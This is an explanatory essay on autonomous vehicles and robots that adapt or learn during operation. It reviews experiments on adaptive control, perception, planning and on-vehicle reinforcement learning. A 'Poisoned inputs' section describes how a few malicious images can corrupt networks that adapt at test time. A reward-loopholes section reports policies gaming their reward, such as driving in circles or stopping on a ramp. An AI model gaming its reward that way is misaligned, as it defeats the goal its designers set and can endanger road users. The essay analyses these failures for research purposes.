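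The controller's reported adaptation time of 7.3 milliseconds is the time it takes to calculate new weights, not the time it takes to learn about the road. The calculation uses the last 20 measurements, which cover 0.4 seconds, so 0.2 seconds after the grip changes, half of them are still from before the change.

The controller took more than half a second to compute its commands, although it was supposed to issue one every 0.02 seconds. The simulation paused during the computation, but at the test speed of 1.5 m/s a real model car would have travelled about 0.8 metres in that time. Most of the delay came from keeping the networks in a form that engineers can inspect while the controller runs, and compiled models are much faster. Spotorno and colleagues cite an adaptive predictive controller on full-scale vehicles that needed about 35 milliseconds. Their own result supports the idea of choosing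 among frozen models, but it does not yet show that this version can drive a real car.

### What a few successful runs can't establish

The X-15-3 survived 64 flights before the accident. If each flight had the same independent chance p of a loss, the probability of 64 safe flights would be (1 − p)^64. That is 5% when p is 4.6%, so the record was compatible with losing one aircraft in every 22 flights. By the same calculation, a hundred successful trajectories, as on the F/A-18, would be compatible with one failure in 34. These figures also assume that future flights resemble the tests. The motor that arced had passed its earlier flights, but at different altitudes.

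A safety pilot makes such tests much less dangerous, but may not notice that learning has gone wrong. NASA found that X-15 pilots usually could not feel when the adapted gain was far from its intended value. They also missed most electronic failures, because the system's backups and changing gains masked the effects. A pilot feels the motion of the aircraft, which may stay normal until the controller has no margin left. A good pilot can also compensate for a bad correction, so a flight may be smooth because of the pilot's skill rather than because the controller learned correctly.

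On a closed course, the car drives the same corners repeatedly. This repetition is ideal for learning, but it makes a model look better than it would on a road where each corner comes once. The course also has no oncoming traffic or pedestrians and few changes of surface, so a car that runs wide loses a few seconds instead of hitting someone.

Short tests are also poorly suited to finding slow drift. At 12 minutes each, the X-15-3's 65 flights add up to about 13 hours. In the earlier stability example, the weak disturbance took twice that long to make the loop fail.

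## Experiments on perception that adapts while driving

The controllers on the X-15, the F-15 and the Neural-Fly drone learned from a measured error, such as the difference between the rotation a pilot wanted and the rotation the aircraft produced. A neural network that interprets camera images usually has no such measurement. If it mistakes a pedestrian in fog for a signpost, neither the next image nor anyone on board supplies the correct label. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using these unlabelled images, so it needs a substitute for the labels.

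### Learning without labels

The most common substitute is the network's own confidence. If a network gives a probability q that an object is a pedestrian, the entropy of that output is

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Entropy is highest at q = 0.5 and zero when the network is certain either way. Fog and darkness tend to push the outputs towards 0.5. Tent, a method from 2021, changes the network's parameters after each batch of images to reduce the entropy. It assumes that the network will become more accurate as it becomes more certain.

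Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, used a slower copy of the network instead. Their method, CoTTA, trains a "student" network to agree with a "teacher", whose parameters θ' follow the student's parameters θ as a moving average:

θ' ← αθ' + (1 − α)θ

With the usual α of 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. CoTTA also resets a small random share of the student's parameters to their original values at each step, to preserve what the network learned before release.

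Many methods change only the network's normalisation layers. Each of these layers subtracts a mean from its input, divides by a standard deviation to get x̂, and outputs γx̂ + β. The simplest adaptation replaces the mean and standard deviation from training with those of the current images, which requires no further training. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, notes that these estimates are noisy when they come from only a few images. Some methods therefore blend them with the training statistics. If the training statistics count as 16 images, one new image has a weight of 1/17. Vision transformers normalise each image separately, so updating batch statistics has no effect on them, and adaptation has to change γ and β or other parameters.

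Suppose that one such layer produces the final pedestrian score z = γx̂ + β, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and that q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A pedestrian in fog gives x̂ = −0.4, so q is 0.40 and the network leans slightly towards "no pedestrian". To lower the entropy, one update step with learning rate η changes the parameters by

Δβ = ηzq(1 − q)

Δγ = ηzq(1 − q)x̂

Since z is negative, β falls. With η = 1, the first step gives β = −0.10 and γ = 1.04, and q drops to 0.37. After ten steps on the same view, q is 0.08. The entropy, which the method is meant to reduce, has fallen from 0.67 to 0.27, but the network now assigns 92% probability to the wrong answer.

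Every other object in the scene passes through the same layer, where γ is now 1.72 and β is −1.80. For a second pedestrian in clearer view, with x̂ = 0.9, the adaptation lowers q from 0.71 to 0.44. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 now misses both pedestrians, although the adaptation changed only two numbers in the network.

### Street scenes in fog, snow and darkness

In a common driving test, researchers train a network on street images taken in clear daytime weather, then run it several times through images of streets in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The score for each class is the overlap between the predicted and true areas as a percentage of their combined area, and the final score is the average across classes. The frozen network's results below come from *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware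 Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), and the others come from *ViDA* (2023).

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Tent, first round | 69.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Tent, third round | 67.5 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| CoTTA, third round | 70.9 | 41.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 58.6 |

Tent brought no improvement at first and then made results worse. CoTTA kept a gain of about two points, and *ViDA*'s method, which trains small added layers, reached 62.3 by the third round. Night was by far the hardest condition, and CoTTA raised the night score by less than a point. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) describes a longer test with artificial disturbances, in which the adaptive method SVDP had lost 5% in fog by the end.

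These tests are short. Each round uses 400 photographs per condition, and a camera taking 30 images a second would capture three rounds' worth in under three minutes. However, successive frames from one street vary much less than separate photographs do.

A pixel score is also a poor measure of where the car would go. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how adaptation affects the planned path in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. They adapted six end-to-end driving networks by changing only γ and β in selected normalisation layers, about 0.01% of the parameters on average. (The paper gives 0.11%, but the counts it lists, such as 30,208 out of 131.82 million, average a tenth of that.) Some of these layers belong to the planner, so the learning is not confined to perception.

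The method lowers the entropy of the perception outputs and uses position error as a second signal. The network predicts the car's current position from the previous image, and the method compares this prediction with the actual position. It keeps an update only if the update reduces the error.

The main tests used recorded drives with artificial disturbances. Heavy image noise raised the average path error of a network called UniAD from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation brought it down to 1.25. The noise also raised the share of planned paths that would have hit something from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation reduced it to 0.72%. Averaged over the networks, adaptation recovered 58% of the path accuracy lost in fog, 26% in snow and 25% under changed brightness. It removed between a fifth and a third of the extra collisions. Adaptation also helped when Fang and colleagues trained a network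 only on Boston drives and tested it in Singapore, cutting the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25% in one district but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another.

A human drove the car in these recordings, which makes the position signal much more informative than it would be if the car were driving itself. If the network predicted a position half a metre to the left of where the human had gone, the difference showed how a competent driver handled that scene. An autonomous car follows its own plan, so if the plan drifts towards the kerb and the steering follows it accurately, the predicted and actual positions agree and the signal shows no error.

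Learning to match a human's path more closely did not always make driving safer. When Fang and colleagues used the position signal without entropy on UniAD, adaptation recovered 20% of the lost path accuracy but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. Using entropy without the position signal reduced collisions but barely improved path accuracy.

On a data-centre processor, an update took 20 milliseconds on average and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. If the next plan has to wait for the update, a car at 20 m/s travels almost a metre in those 47 milliseconds.

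### Collapse over long runs

In these recorded-drive tests, Fang and colleagues restored the original parameters at the start of each scene, which lasts about 20 seconds. A car that adapts without such resets could accumulate errors for hours. The longest tests of this accumulation come from image classification, in which a network names the main object in a photograph.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test in which one artificial disturbance gradually gives way to another. Each run uses 7.5 million images, equivalent to almost three days of driving with a camera that takes 30 images a second. It defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same network without adaptation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three levels of difficulty.

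| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Of the published methods that kept training the network, only EATA outperformed the frozen network at every level. EATA skips uncertain images and keeps the parameters close to their original values. On a vision transformer, however, it collapsed too, scoring 38.5% at the medium level against the frozen network's 42.0%. Restoring all the parameters every 1,000 steps worked better than any of the more elaborate methods. At 64 images a step, this means one reset every 36 minutes of video.

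Collapse happens when the process in the pedestrian example repeats many times. The network gives a wrong answer with more confidence, the change to its shared parameters causes errors on other images, and it then learns from those errors too. Eventually it assigns almost everything to a few classes. The version that changed only the normalisation statistics estimated them afresh for each batch, so errors could not accumulate.

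CoTTA also resets parameters, but only a few at a time. In the version that Press and colleagues tested, it restored a random 0.1% of them to their original values at each step, so each parameter was reset once every 1,000 steps on average. CoTTA collapsed even though this is as often as with the full reset. A likely reason is that it never restores the whole network at once, so the drifted parameters keep producing the labels from which the restored ones learn.

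In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to the teacher. After n steps, the original parameters have a weight of αⁿ in the teacher's moving average. With α = 0.999, this falls below 1% after about 4,600 steps, or less than eight minutes at ten steps a second. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of earlier versions of the student, including their mistakes.

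Their remedy was to freeze the teacher and let only the student learn. Four methods with updating teachers fell at least a point below a network that did no learning in 21 of 40 long tests, compared with three when the teachers were frozen. But a frozen teacher can also limit what the student learns. In one test where CoTTA had been working well, freezing the teacher cut its accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. The methods with updating teachers also collapsed more often with 10 images per step than with 64, and accuracy fell when successive images showed the same class. Both findings matter for driving because a car's camera supplies few images at a time, and successive images show much the same street.

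Fang and colleagues also use a moving reference. They cap the distance between each parameter and a moving average of its recent values at 0.005, but the average can move by 0.001 per step. At ten steps a second, the cap would allow parameters whose usual size is around 1 to drift by 36 in an hour. Their rule for rejecting updates would probably stop the drift long before that.

#### Results since 2025

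Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) improve on fixed resets in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. They reset the network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and they restore only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. They added these selective resets to ROID, a method that keeps mixing in the original parameters. On the hard level, ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with selective resets, while the frozen network scored 1.3%. But the recent method PALM (2025) was unstable, scoring 1.6% on the easy level, where the frozen network scored 33.9%.

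The value of resets is still in dispute. According to *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), every reset method did worse than plain ROID on the hard level with a vision transformer. Lim and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of network: accuracy was 14.3% for plain ROID and 25.7% with fixed resets. ROID's accuracy varied widely between their runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the choice of runs may explain part of the disagreement. According to both papers, a reset can discard useful learning, and its benefit is limited by the quality of the original network.

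Most of these long tests use artificially damaged photographs, so they are better evidence of how adaptation fails than of how soon it would fail in a car. They also leave out a drawback of resetting. In one of Lim and colleagues' tests, accuracy with fixed resets fell from 36.9% to 34.0% at a single change of conditions. On the road, a reset would suddenly give the planner a different detector to work with, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Resetting while the car is parked would be safer, but the interval between resets would then depend on the length of the trip.

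Adaptation also has to keep up with changes in weather and lighting. Wang and colleagues mention a camera that is suddenly overexposed as the car leaves a tunnel, which may be over before the system has made many updates. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) report a small experiment on rotated images of digits in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. Monitored retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly.

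### Learning from the ground itself

Some vehicles can learn from a more reliable source than their own predictions. In October 2005 Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford University team had converted, won a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert. Its lasers could measure the shape of the ground accurately, but only for a little over 20 metres ahead. If Stanley could brake at 4 m/s² on dirt, it needed 16 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 31 metres from 35, so it could not safely drive at the higher speed using the lasers alone.

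The camera had a longer range than the lasers but could not identify road on its own, and the desert track kept changing colour. The software therefore took the part of the camera image showing ground that the lasers had just found to be flat and described its colours with a small set of statistical clusters. It then marked more distant pixels of similar colour as drivable. It updated the clusters continually during the race, adjusting them gradually if the new colours resembled the old ones and replacing a cluster if they did not.

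Each label came from a laser measurement, so the camera system's mistakes could not become labels for its later classifications. The team also had Stanley steer by its lasers, and let the camera's view of the distant road affect only the speed. If that view was not clear, Stanley slowed to a speed at which the lasers were enough. Mistaking road for rock therefore only slowed Stanley down. The opposite mistake was more dangerous because Stanley could reach the rock too fast to react to what its lasers detected, but it still could not make Stanley steer off the track.

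More recent ground robots learn from their own movement. Wild Visual Navigation, which a team from ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford published in 2023, lets a four-legged robot learn which ground it can cross while a person steers it. The training label is how closely the robot's measured speed matches its commanded speed. A pretrained vision network supplies fixed features, and a small network on top learns to predict the label from them. The robot can learn that it walks easily through tall grass, which a laser sensor would register as a solid obstacle. The team reported useful results after less than five minutes of training in the field, and the robot then followed a footpath for 1.4 kilometres.

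This evidence is physical, but it covers only the places where the robot has been. If the robot wrongly predicts that it can cross a bog, it soon gets data from its legs that corrects the error. But if it wrongly predicts that dry leaves are impassable, it avoids them from then on and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The labels also describe the ground, not people. A wheel or leg can safely measure grip and resistance thousands of times, but a car cannot acceptably learn by contact that a shape was a pedestrian.

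### Forecasts that adapt

Software that predicts where another road user will be in four seconds can check its forecast four seconds later, without anyone supplying the right answer. In 2023 a team from Nvidia, Google and Stanford University used this to adapt a forecasting network to new places. As in Neural-Fly, the network computes features and only its final linear layer adapts during operation. The team found that this layer adapted efficiently to unfamiliar environments in several sets of recorded traffic. Because recorded traffic can't react to the forecasts, the experiments tested the predictions but not the decisions a car would base on them.

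Suppose a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. It needs 5 seconds to clear the lane, and its planner requires 2 more seconds of margin. An oncoming car 90 metres away at 15 m/s will arrive in 6 seconds, so the car waits. Over the following days, the forecaster learns that local drivers slow to an average of 12 m/s near a turning car. In the same situation, it now predicts an arrival in 7.5 seconds, and the planner accepts the gap. If the oncoming driver does not slow down, the margin is 1 second.

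That changes one local decision, but it also changes the data the forecaster records. Once the car starts turning into smaller gaps, oncoming drivers have to brake, and the forecaster records more drivers slowing down. Its forecasts become more accurate, so a check on forecast error would show only improvement, even though other people are doing more to avoid a crash.

### A planner tuned to the old detector

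Engineers choose a planner's margins and thresholds to suit the errors of the vehicle's perception system. Suppose that a detector finds a real obstacle in 90% of frames and reports a false one in 5% of frames without an obstacle. To reduce false braking, the planner brakes only after three detections in a row. If frames are independent, a real obstacle triggers the brakes after 3.7 frames on average, or 0.37 seconds at ten frames a second. Any three consecutive frames without an obstacle have a 0.0125% chance of triggering them.

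Now the detector adapts and reports obstacles less readily. Its false-report rate falls to 1%, but it detects a real obstacle in only 60% of the frames that contain one. If one frame in 20 contains an obstacle, the share of correct answers rises from 94.8% to 97.1%, so a test of the detector alone would show an improvement. But three detections in a row now take 9.1 frames, over half a second longer than before. At 20 m/s the car travels almost 11 metres further before it brakes, which is about the difference between a safe stop and a crash in the earlier braking example.

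The new detector is nearly as good as the old one if the planner changes too. A rule requiring two detections in a row would keep false braking at about the old level and cut the wait to 4.4 frames. The danger comes from pairing the new detector with the old rule. If different teams own the detector and the planner, neither may have tested that combination.

Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, simulate a system in which a network predicts whether a robot is about to collide with another and a controller decides whether the robot moves or waits. When the network's accuracy drops, a second copy retrains on the observed errors. The software then measures how often the new network makes each kind of mistake and recalculates the controller's settings from those rates before switching to the new network.

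In one experiment of about 150,000 steps, the robot avoided collisions 90.5% of the time with this system, 78.6% with everything frozen, and 81.2% with random guessing. The frozen network was right 68.6% of the time and random guessing only half the time, so accuracy was a poor guide to safety even in this very simple task. In conditions unlike its training, a network can miss most real collisions and still get the more common safe cases right, whereas random guesses make the robot wait half the time. Fan and Lin always updated the network and the controller together, so they did not measure how much harm a new network would do with the old controller.

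#### Closed-loop tests

Closed-loop tests of perception that adapts while driving seem uncommon. Fang and colleagues ran one in a driving simulator, with heavy image noise on ten routes. The test's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for offences.

| Network | Score without noise | Score with noise | Score with noise and adaptation | Routes with a collision, in the same order |
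|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 5, 7, 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 6, 7, 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 2, 8, 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 3, 7, 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 2, 4, 3 |

The score rose for all five networks even though they had no human's path to learn from, which is encouraging. Noise raised the number of runs with a collision from 18 to 33 out of 50, and adaptation brought it down to 28. However, one network accounted for three of the five runs in which adaptation prevented a crash, and two networks crashed on as many routes as they had before adapting. Where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted score, which favours adaptation. TCP-traj also did better with noise and adaptation than without noise, which may well be chance with only ten routes.

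Fang and colleagues compare a network that adapts with one that does not, both in bad conditions. The comparison does not show what happens when conditions improve again and the adapted parameters remain. The researchers leave the question of when to pause and resume adaptation to later work.

### Poisoned inputs

A frozen network processes each image separately, so a malicious image can normally affect only its own result. In 2023 a team led from Princeton University showed that test-time adaptation removes this protection. A small share of malicious images in a batch caused networks to misclassify the other, unaltered images. The attack worked on six adaptation methods. One way it works is through the normalisation statistics that the batch shares, and relying more on the statistics from training made the networks harder to attack.

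The team tested image classification, not vehicles. If a vehicle keeps its adapted parameters from one image to the next, the harm could outlast the malicious image. Resetting the parameters would end the harm, but a fleet that pooled such updates could spread it to other cars.

Physical evidence makes poisoning harder, because an attacker would have had to mislead Stanley's lasers as well as its camera. But it helps only when the measurements are accurate. When Fang and colleagues added motion blur and positioning errors of about 4 metres and 10 degrees, adaptation did not make UniAD's planned paths more accurate, although fewer of the adapted paths led to collisions. With errors of half a metre and one degree, adaptation recovered 72% of the lost accuracy.

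## Experiments on driving policies that learn on the vehicle

When a driving policy learns on the vehicle, its rules for responding to inputs change, and a single update can alter the route, speed and choice of manoeuvre together. An adapting detector changes the planner's inputs but leaves the planner's rules for responding to them unchanged.

Most experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning. The vehicle acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. To find better actions, the policy also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are unknown. This is harmless in a simulator but may cause a crash on a road.

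### One update of a driving policy

Many methods learn two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts V, the total future reward from the current situation, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. After every step, the method compares what happened with what the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the policy's parameters θ change to make the chosen action a more likely:

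θ ← θ + αδ ∂ log π(a)/∂θ

π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ = 1, and multiplies it by the sharpness of the bend ahead, c, to get z = θc. It steers by 10z degrees on average and drives at 8 − 4z m/s. In a gentle bend with c = 0.5, it steers by 5 degrees on average and drives at 6 m/s. To explore, the policy varies its steering with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and this time it tries 7 degrees. The car stays closer to the middle of the lane, and δ = 1 + 0.9 × 23 − 20 = 1.7. With α = 0.02, θ rises by 0.02 × 1.7 × 2.5 = 0.085.

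The policy now steers more sharply in this bend, as intended. In a bend twice as sharp, it also now drives at 3.7 m/s instead of 4, although the trial contained no evidence about speed. If the trial had gone as badly as it went well, θ would have fallen by the same amount, and the car would have driven faster and steered less in every bend. A real network has many more parameters, so it can separate steering from speed better, but it still shares most of them between situations.

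### Wayve's lane-following car

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving policy that learned on a two-seat electric Renault Twizy at the British company Wayve. The car had to follow 250 metres of private road. The policy received images from one camera and the car's current speed and steering angle, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The total reward therefore depended mainly on how far the car got before a takeover.

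The safety driver decided what counted as failure and then drove the car back to the middle of the lane. The on-board computer trained the networks during this pause of about 25 seconds. The software explored by adding random noise to the policy's commands. The noise had to be varied enough for the policy to learn from the results, but predictable enough for the driver to tolerate.

A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers to cover the road. A policy that learned from raw images needed one after 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training. A version that first compressed the images with another network needed none after 11 episodes and 15 minutes, having driven 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road. These are the best results for each version, measured on the same road where the car had trained.

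The experiment showed that a real car can learn a simple driving task from very little experience. But according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve's demonstration on city streets a year later used a policy trained to imitate expert drivers, a method that requires no exploration.

### The October 2026 ground-vehicle study

A group at Tianjin University has tried two ways to make exploration safer on a ground vehicle. One, described in *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used no reward. When a human supervisor took over, the method gave the supervisor's action a value of 1 and the policy's rejected action −1. The policy started out random, so the supervisor had to intervene very often at first.

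Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, started from demonstrations instead and had a safety filter intervene. A human drove the vehicle past obstacles 24 times, 12 times on each side. A policy that averaged these drives could steer straight at an obstacle, so the researchers used a flow model, which turns random noise into a target point for the vehicle and can guide it past on either side.

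In SOAR-Flow, the policy chooses a target ten times a second. Before the vehicle moves towards it, a model predictive controller calculates the path and checks it against control barrier functions like those described earlier. If the path fails, the filter looks for a target that passes. The policy learns from these corrections, and an additional network predicts how much correction each action will lead to later. This teaches the policy to move into a better position early instead of relying on the filter at the last moment. The method gives this guidance less weight as the predicted need for correction falls.

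The safety theorem assumes that the filter can always find a feasible target, and it allows for errors in the vehicle model. Suppose the barrier function measures the distance to a safety limit in metres and may shrink by at most a tenth of its value per step. If the model is wrong by up to 2 centimetres at each step, the theorem guarantees only that the vehicle goes no more than 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 metres beyond the limit.

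The vehicle alternated between two layouts as it learned. In one, an obstacle blocked a route that the human had demonstrated. The other was a figure of eight around two obstacles. The table gives the results of 20 trials per task. A trial succeeded if the vehicle arrived without a collision, a road departure or any other safety violation.

| Controller | Blocked route, success | Blocked route, actions corrected | Figure of eight, success | New corner, success |
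|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictive controller with barrier functions | 100% | – | 95% | 85% |
| Policy trained only on the demonstrations | 85% | 4.31% | 65% | 55% |
| Comparison method, Gaussian-DSAC | 95% | 2.46% | 90% | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 0.68% | 100% | 95% |

The researchers measured success rates with the filter's corrections to the learned policies switched off, but kept the predictive controller that tracked the targets. They measured correction rates with the filter on. At ten decisions a second, a rate of 0.68% is about one correction every 15 seconds, compared with one every 2.3 seconds before online learning. The final policy also completed all 20 trials with corrections off, so many of the remaining corrections may have been precautionary.

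Learning clearly improved on the demonstrations. On the new corner, success rose from 11 to 19 trials out of 20, which is unlikely to be chance. SOAR-Flow's advantage over the fixed controller is much less certain. It succeeded in 59 of 60 trials across the three tasks, compared with 56 for the fixed controller. It also finished the figure of eight 8% faster, with slightly more clearance. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

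#### What the frozen test shows

The new corner combined a 90-degree bend with two obstacles. Li and colleagues did not use this layout for demonstrations, training, tuning or choosing the final version, and they froze the policy before testing it there. The result is therefore good evidence that skills learned on two layouts transferred to a third.

This evidence is about a frozen model, and a manufacturer could collect the same kind before any release. It doesn't show whether the policy would have kept its success on the first two layouts if it had continued learning at the corner, or whether it would have been equally safe after another thousand updates. Alternating between the training tasks and storing data from both also protects against forgetting. A delivery robot that moves to a new district can keep its old data, but it can't return to the old district every few minutes to practise.

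#### Learning to depend on the filter

The group's simulations, which trained each policy for a million steps, show how learning behind a filter can go wrong. With the filter off, a version that learned only from the critic's estimates succeeded in 42% of trials, compared with 70% for the policy it started from. When on, the filter had to correct 37% of this version's actions. The version also accumulated about 100 times as much safety cost as SOAR-Flow during protected training, so the filter's effectiveness depended heavily on the policy it was correcting.

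Another method, Cal-QL, raised success from 70% to 88%, but its correction rate also rose, from 3.3% to 5.3%. A policy can become better at its task while relying more on the filter, and anyone who watched only the filtered vehicle could miss the increased reliance.

### An update at every step

Wayve's car stopped between episodes to learn. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at TU Wien that removes this pause. After every step, it updates a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The method keeps a running record of how each parameter affected recent actions, so it doesn't have to store a drive and work backwards through it.

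In a simulated racing game, networks trained on three laps by an average human player drove badly, with average rewards from −363 to 181 depending on the type of network. After ten laps of learning, the averages rose to between 748 and 788. When the researchers then added a constant error of 0.2 radians to the steering, the networks recovered only partly. One type improved from −423 to 143. The results after this change varied greatly between runs.

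The physical tests used a one-tenth-scale car that followed a line on the floor using an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole images. A human operator watched and moved the car back when it strayed. For most networks, the reward fell at first, probably because the critic started with random parameters and its early feedback was poor. The reward then rose above its original level within ten laps.

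A steering error of 0.1 radians caused more trouble:

| Test | Reward before the change | First full lap after it | Best lap after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering error, another run | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering error and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

Learning regained only 12% to 47% of the lost reward, although the paper describes the recovery as reaching levels comparable to the initial rewards. A constant steering error is a single number, so a calibration update would be the more natural remedy. Openpilot's parameter learner estimates such an offset directly, without changing the driving policy.

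To compute the reward, the researchers mapped the test area, marked the desired path on the map and tracked the car's position, so this reward would not be available on an unmapped road. A vehicle that can already measure its distance from the desired path could often follow it with an ordinary controller.

Lemmel and colleagues report that, with badly chosen settings, the simulated car gradually came to a stop. As long as results were worse than the critic predicted, each update made the chosen action less likely and spread the policy over a wider range of actions, including more braking. The researchers "strongly discourage" using the method in safety-critical applications such as steering vehicles that carry people.

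### Centaur and the uncertain planner

A planner can also learn without a reward, by reducing its own uncertainty. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) applies the test-time training used in perception to an end-to-end planner that scores 8,192 possible trajectories and picks the best. Centaur samples 100 of these trajectories, groups them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. The measure of uncertainty is again entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is direction i's share of the total score.

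Before planning, the method takes one learning step that lowers H, using gradients from the last four frames. The step changes only the part of the network that scores trajectories, and the perception networks stay frozen. In one roundabout scene, the original planner chose a single high-scoring trajectory to the left, although most trajectories in that direction had low scores. After the update, it correctly chose a trajectory to the right.

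All the main results come from recorded drives. The overall driving score rose from 90.3 to 92.6, close to the human drivers' 94.8, and the score for keeping a safe time to collision rose from 93.9 to 98.0. A conventional fallback layer, which replaced uncertain plans with cautious ones, scored about 65 because the car hardly moved.

Most categories improved, but on 11 difficult scenes that required yielding, for instance to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3, a loss the average doesn't show. Eleven scenes is a small sample, but a loss in this category matters. Sima and colleagues also show with an example that the update can't correct a planner that is confidently wrong.

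The method has an advantage in these tests that it would lack on the road. Its sampling favours trajectories to which a scoring program with access to the correct answers gave high average scores across the test set. The tests were also open-loop, and the researchers list closed-loop testing as future work.

### Forgetting earlier skills

A policy that learns from recent driving can lose skills that recent driving doesn't use. The policy also influences which skills go unused, because its decisions determine the situations it encounters later, as *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that a failure does not show which decision caused it or what the right decision would have been.

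More training can make a driving model worse. In the closed-loop simulations of *MindDrive* (2025), a model did best after two rounds of online reinforcement learning. Further rounds cut its success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the paper attributes to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on the whole planner gave an almost perfect collision score of 0.99, but the car became too cautious and made little progress. A method that limited forgetting matched the collision score and reduced the number of forgotten cases by 41%.

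Forgetting can also come late. In *ContinualDrive*, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one in Tianjin) updated each planner on seven groups of scenarios in turn. The planner that collapsed when updated through adapters averaged about 0.79 over the first six updates, only slightly below its original score. It collapsed at the seventh update, on a group named after stationary scenes, so a trial with only six updates would have missed the collapse.

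Mixing in stored examples prevented this collapse. Restricting the direction of each update to protect what the planner had learned from earlier groups also worked. The final score with this method was 0.832, though a repeat with a different random seed gave 0.745. The vehicle therefore needs either a store of representative old data or a reliable description of what it must not change.

### Loopholes in the reward

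Unlike forgetting, which lowers a policy's measured performance, a badly specified reward can make the policy worse at driving while its measured performance improves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a common loophole in which an agent drives in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal.

In an example from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), small policies let a car merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped it to exploit the reward. If the reward is the average speed of eleven cars, for instance, and they all slow to 17 m/s when the car merges, the average is 17 m/s. If the car stops on the ramp while the other ten continue at 20 m/s, the average is 18.2 m/s, and more capable learning finds this second solution more easily.

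*Reward (Mis)design* reports no such blatant failures in published work on autonomous driving, perhaps because researchers adjust their rewards by trial and error until the loopholes disappear. A policy that keeps learning in service could find a loophole after researchers have stopped adjusting its reward. Kendall and colleagues recognised that Wayve's reward had a loophole, since a car could prevent takeovers by avoiding difficult manoeuvres such as right turns in Britain.

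Learning from human takeovers removes the need to write a reward function, but the training signal then depends on the supervisor's attention. If a supervisor lets the vehicle pass cyclists with half a metre to spare, the policy receives no signal that this is wrong.

### Undoing a bad update

Wayve's system had an "undo" command that restored the model to its state before an episode. It was meant to discard episodes that had ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road. It could also remove a bad update if someone recognised it before too many more updates followed.

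Lemmel and colleagues instead added a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. This limits drift but doesn't restore a known policy. In their steering tests, the car had to learn to correct the problem while driving badly.

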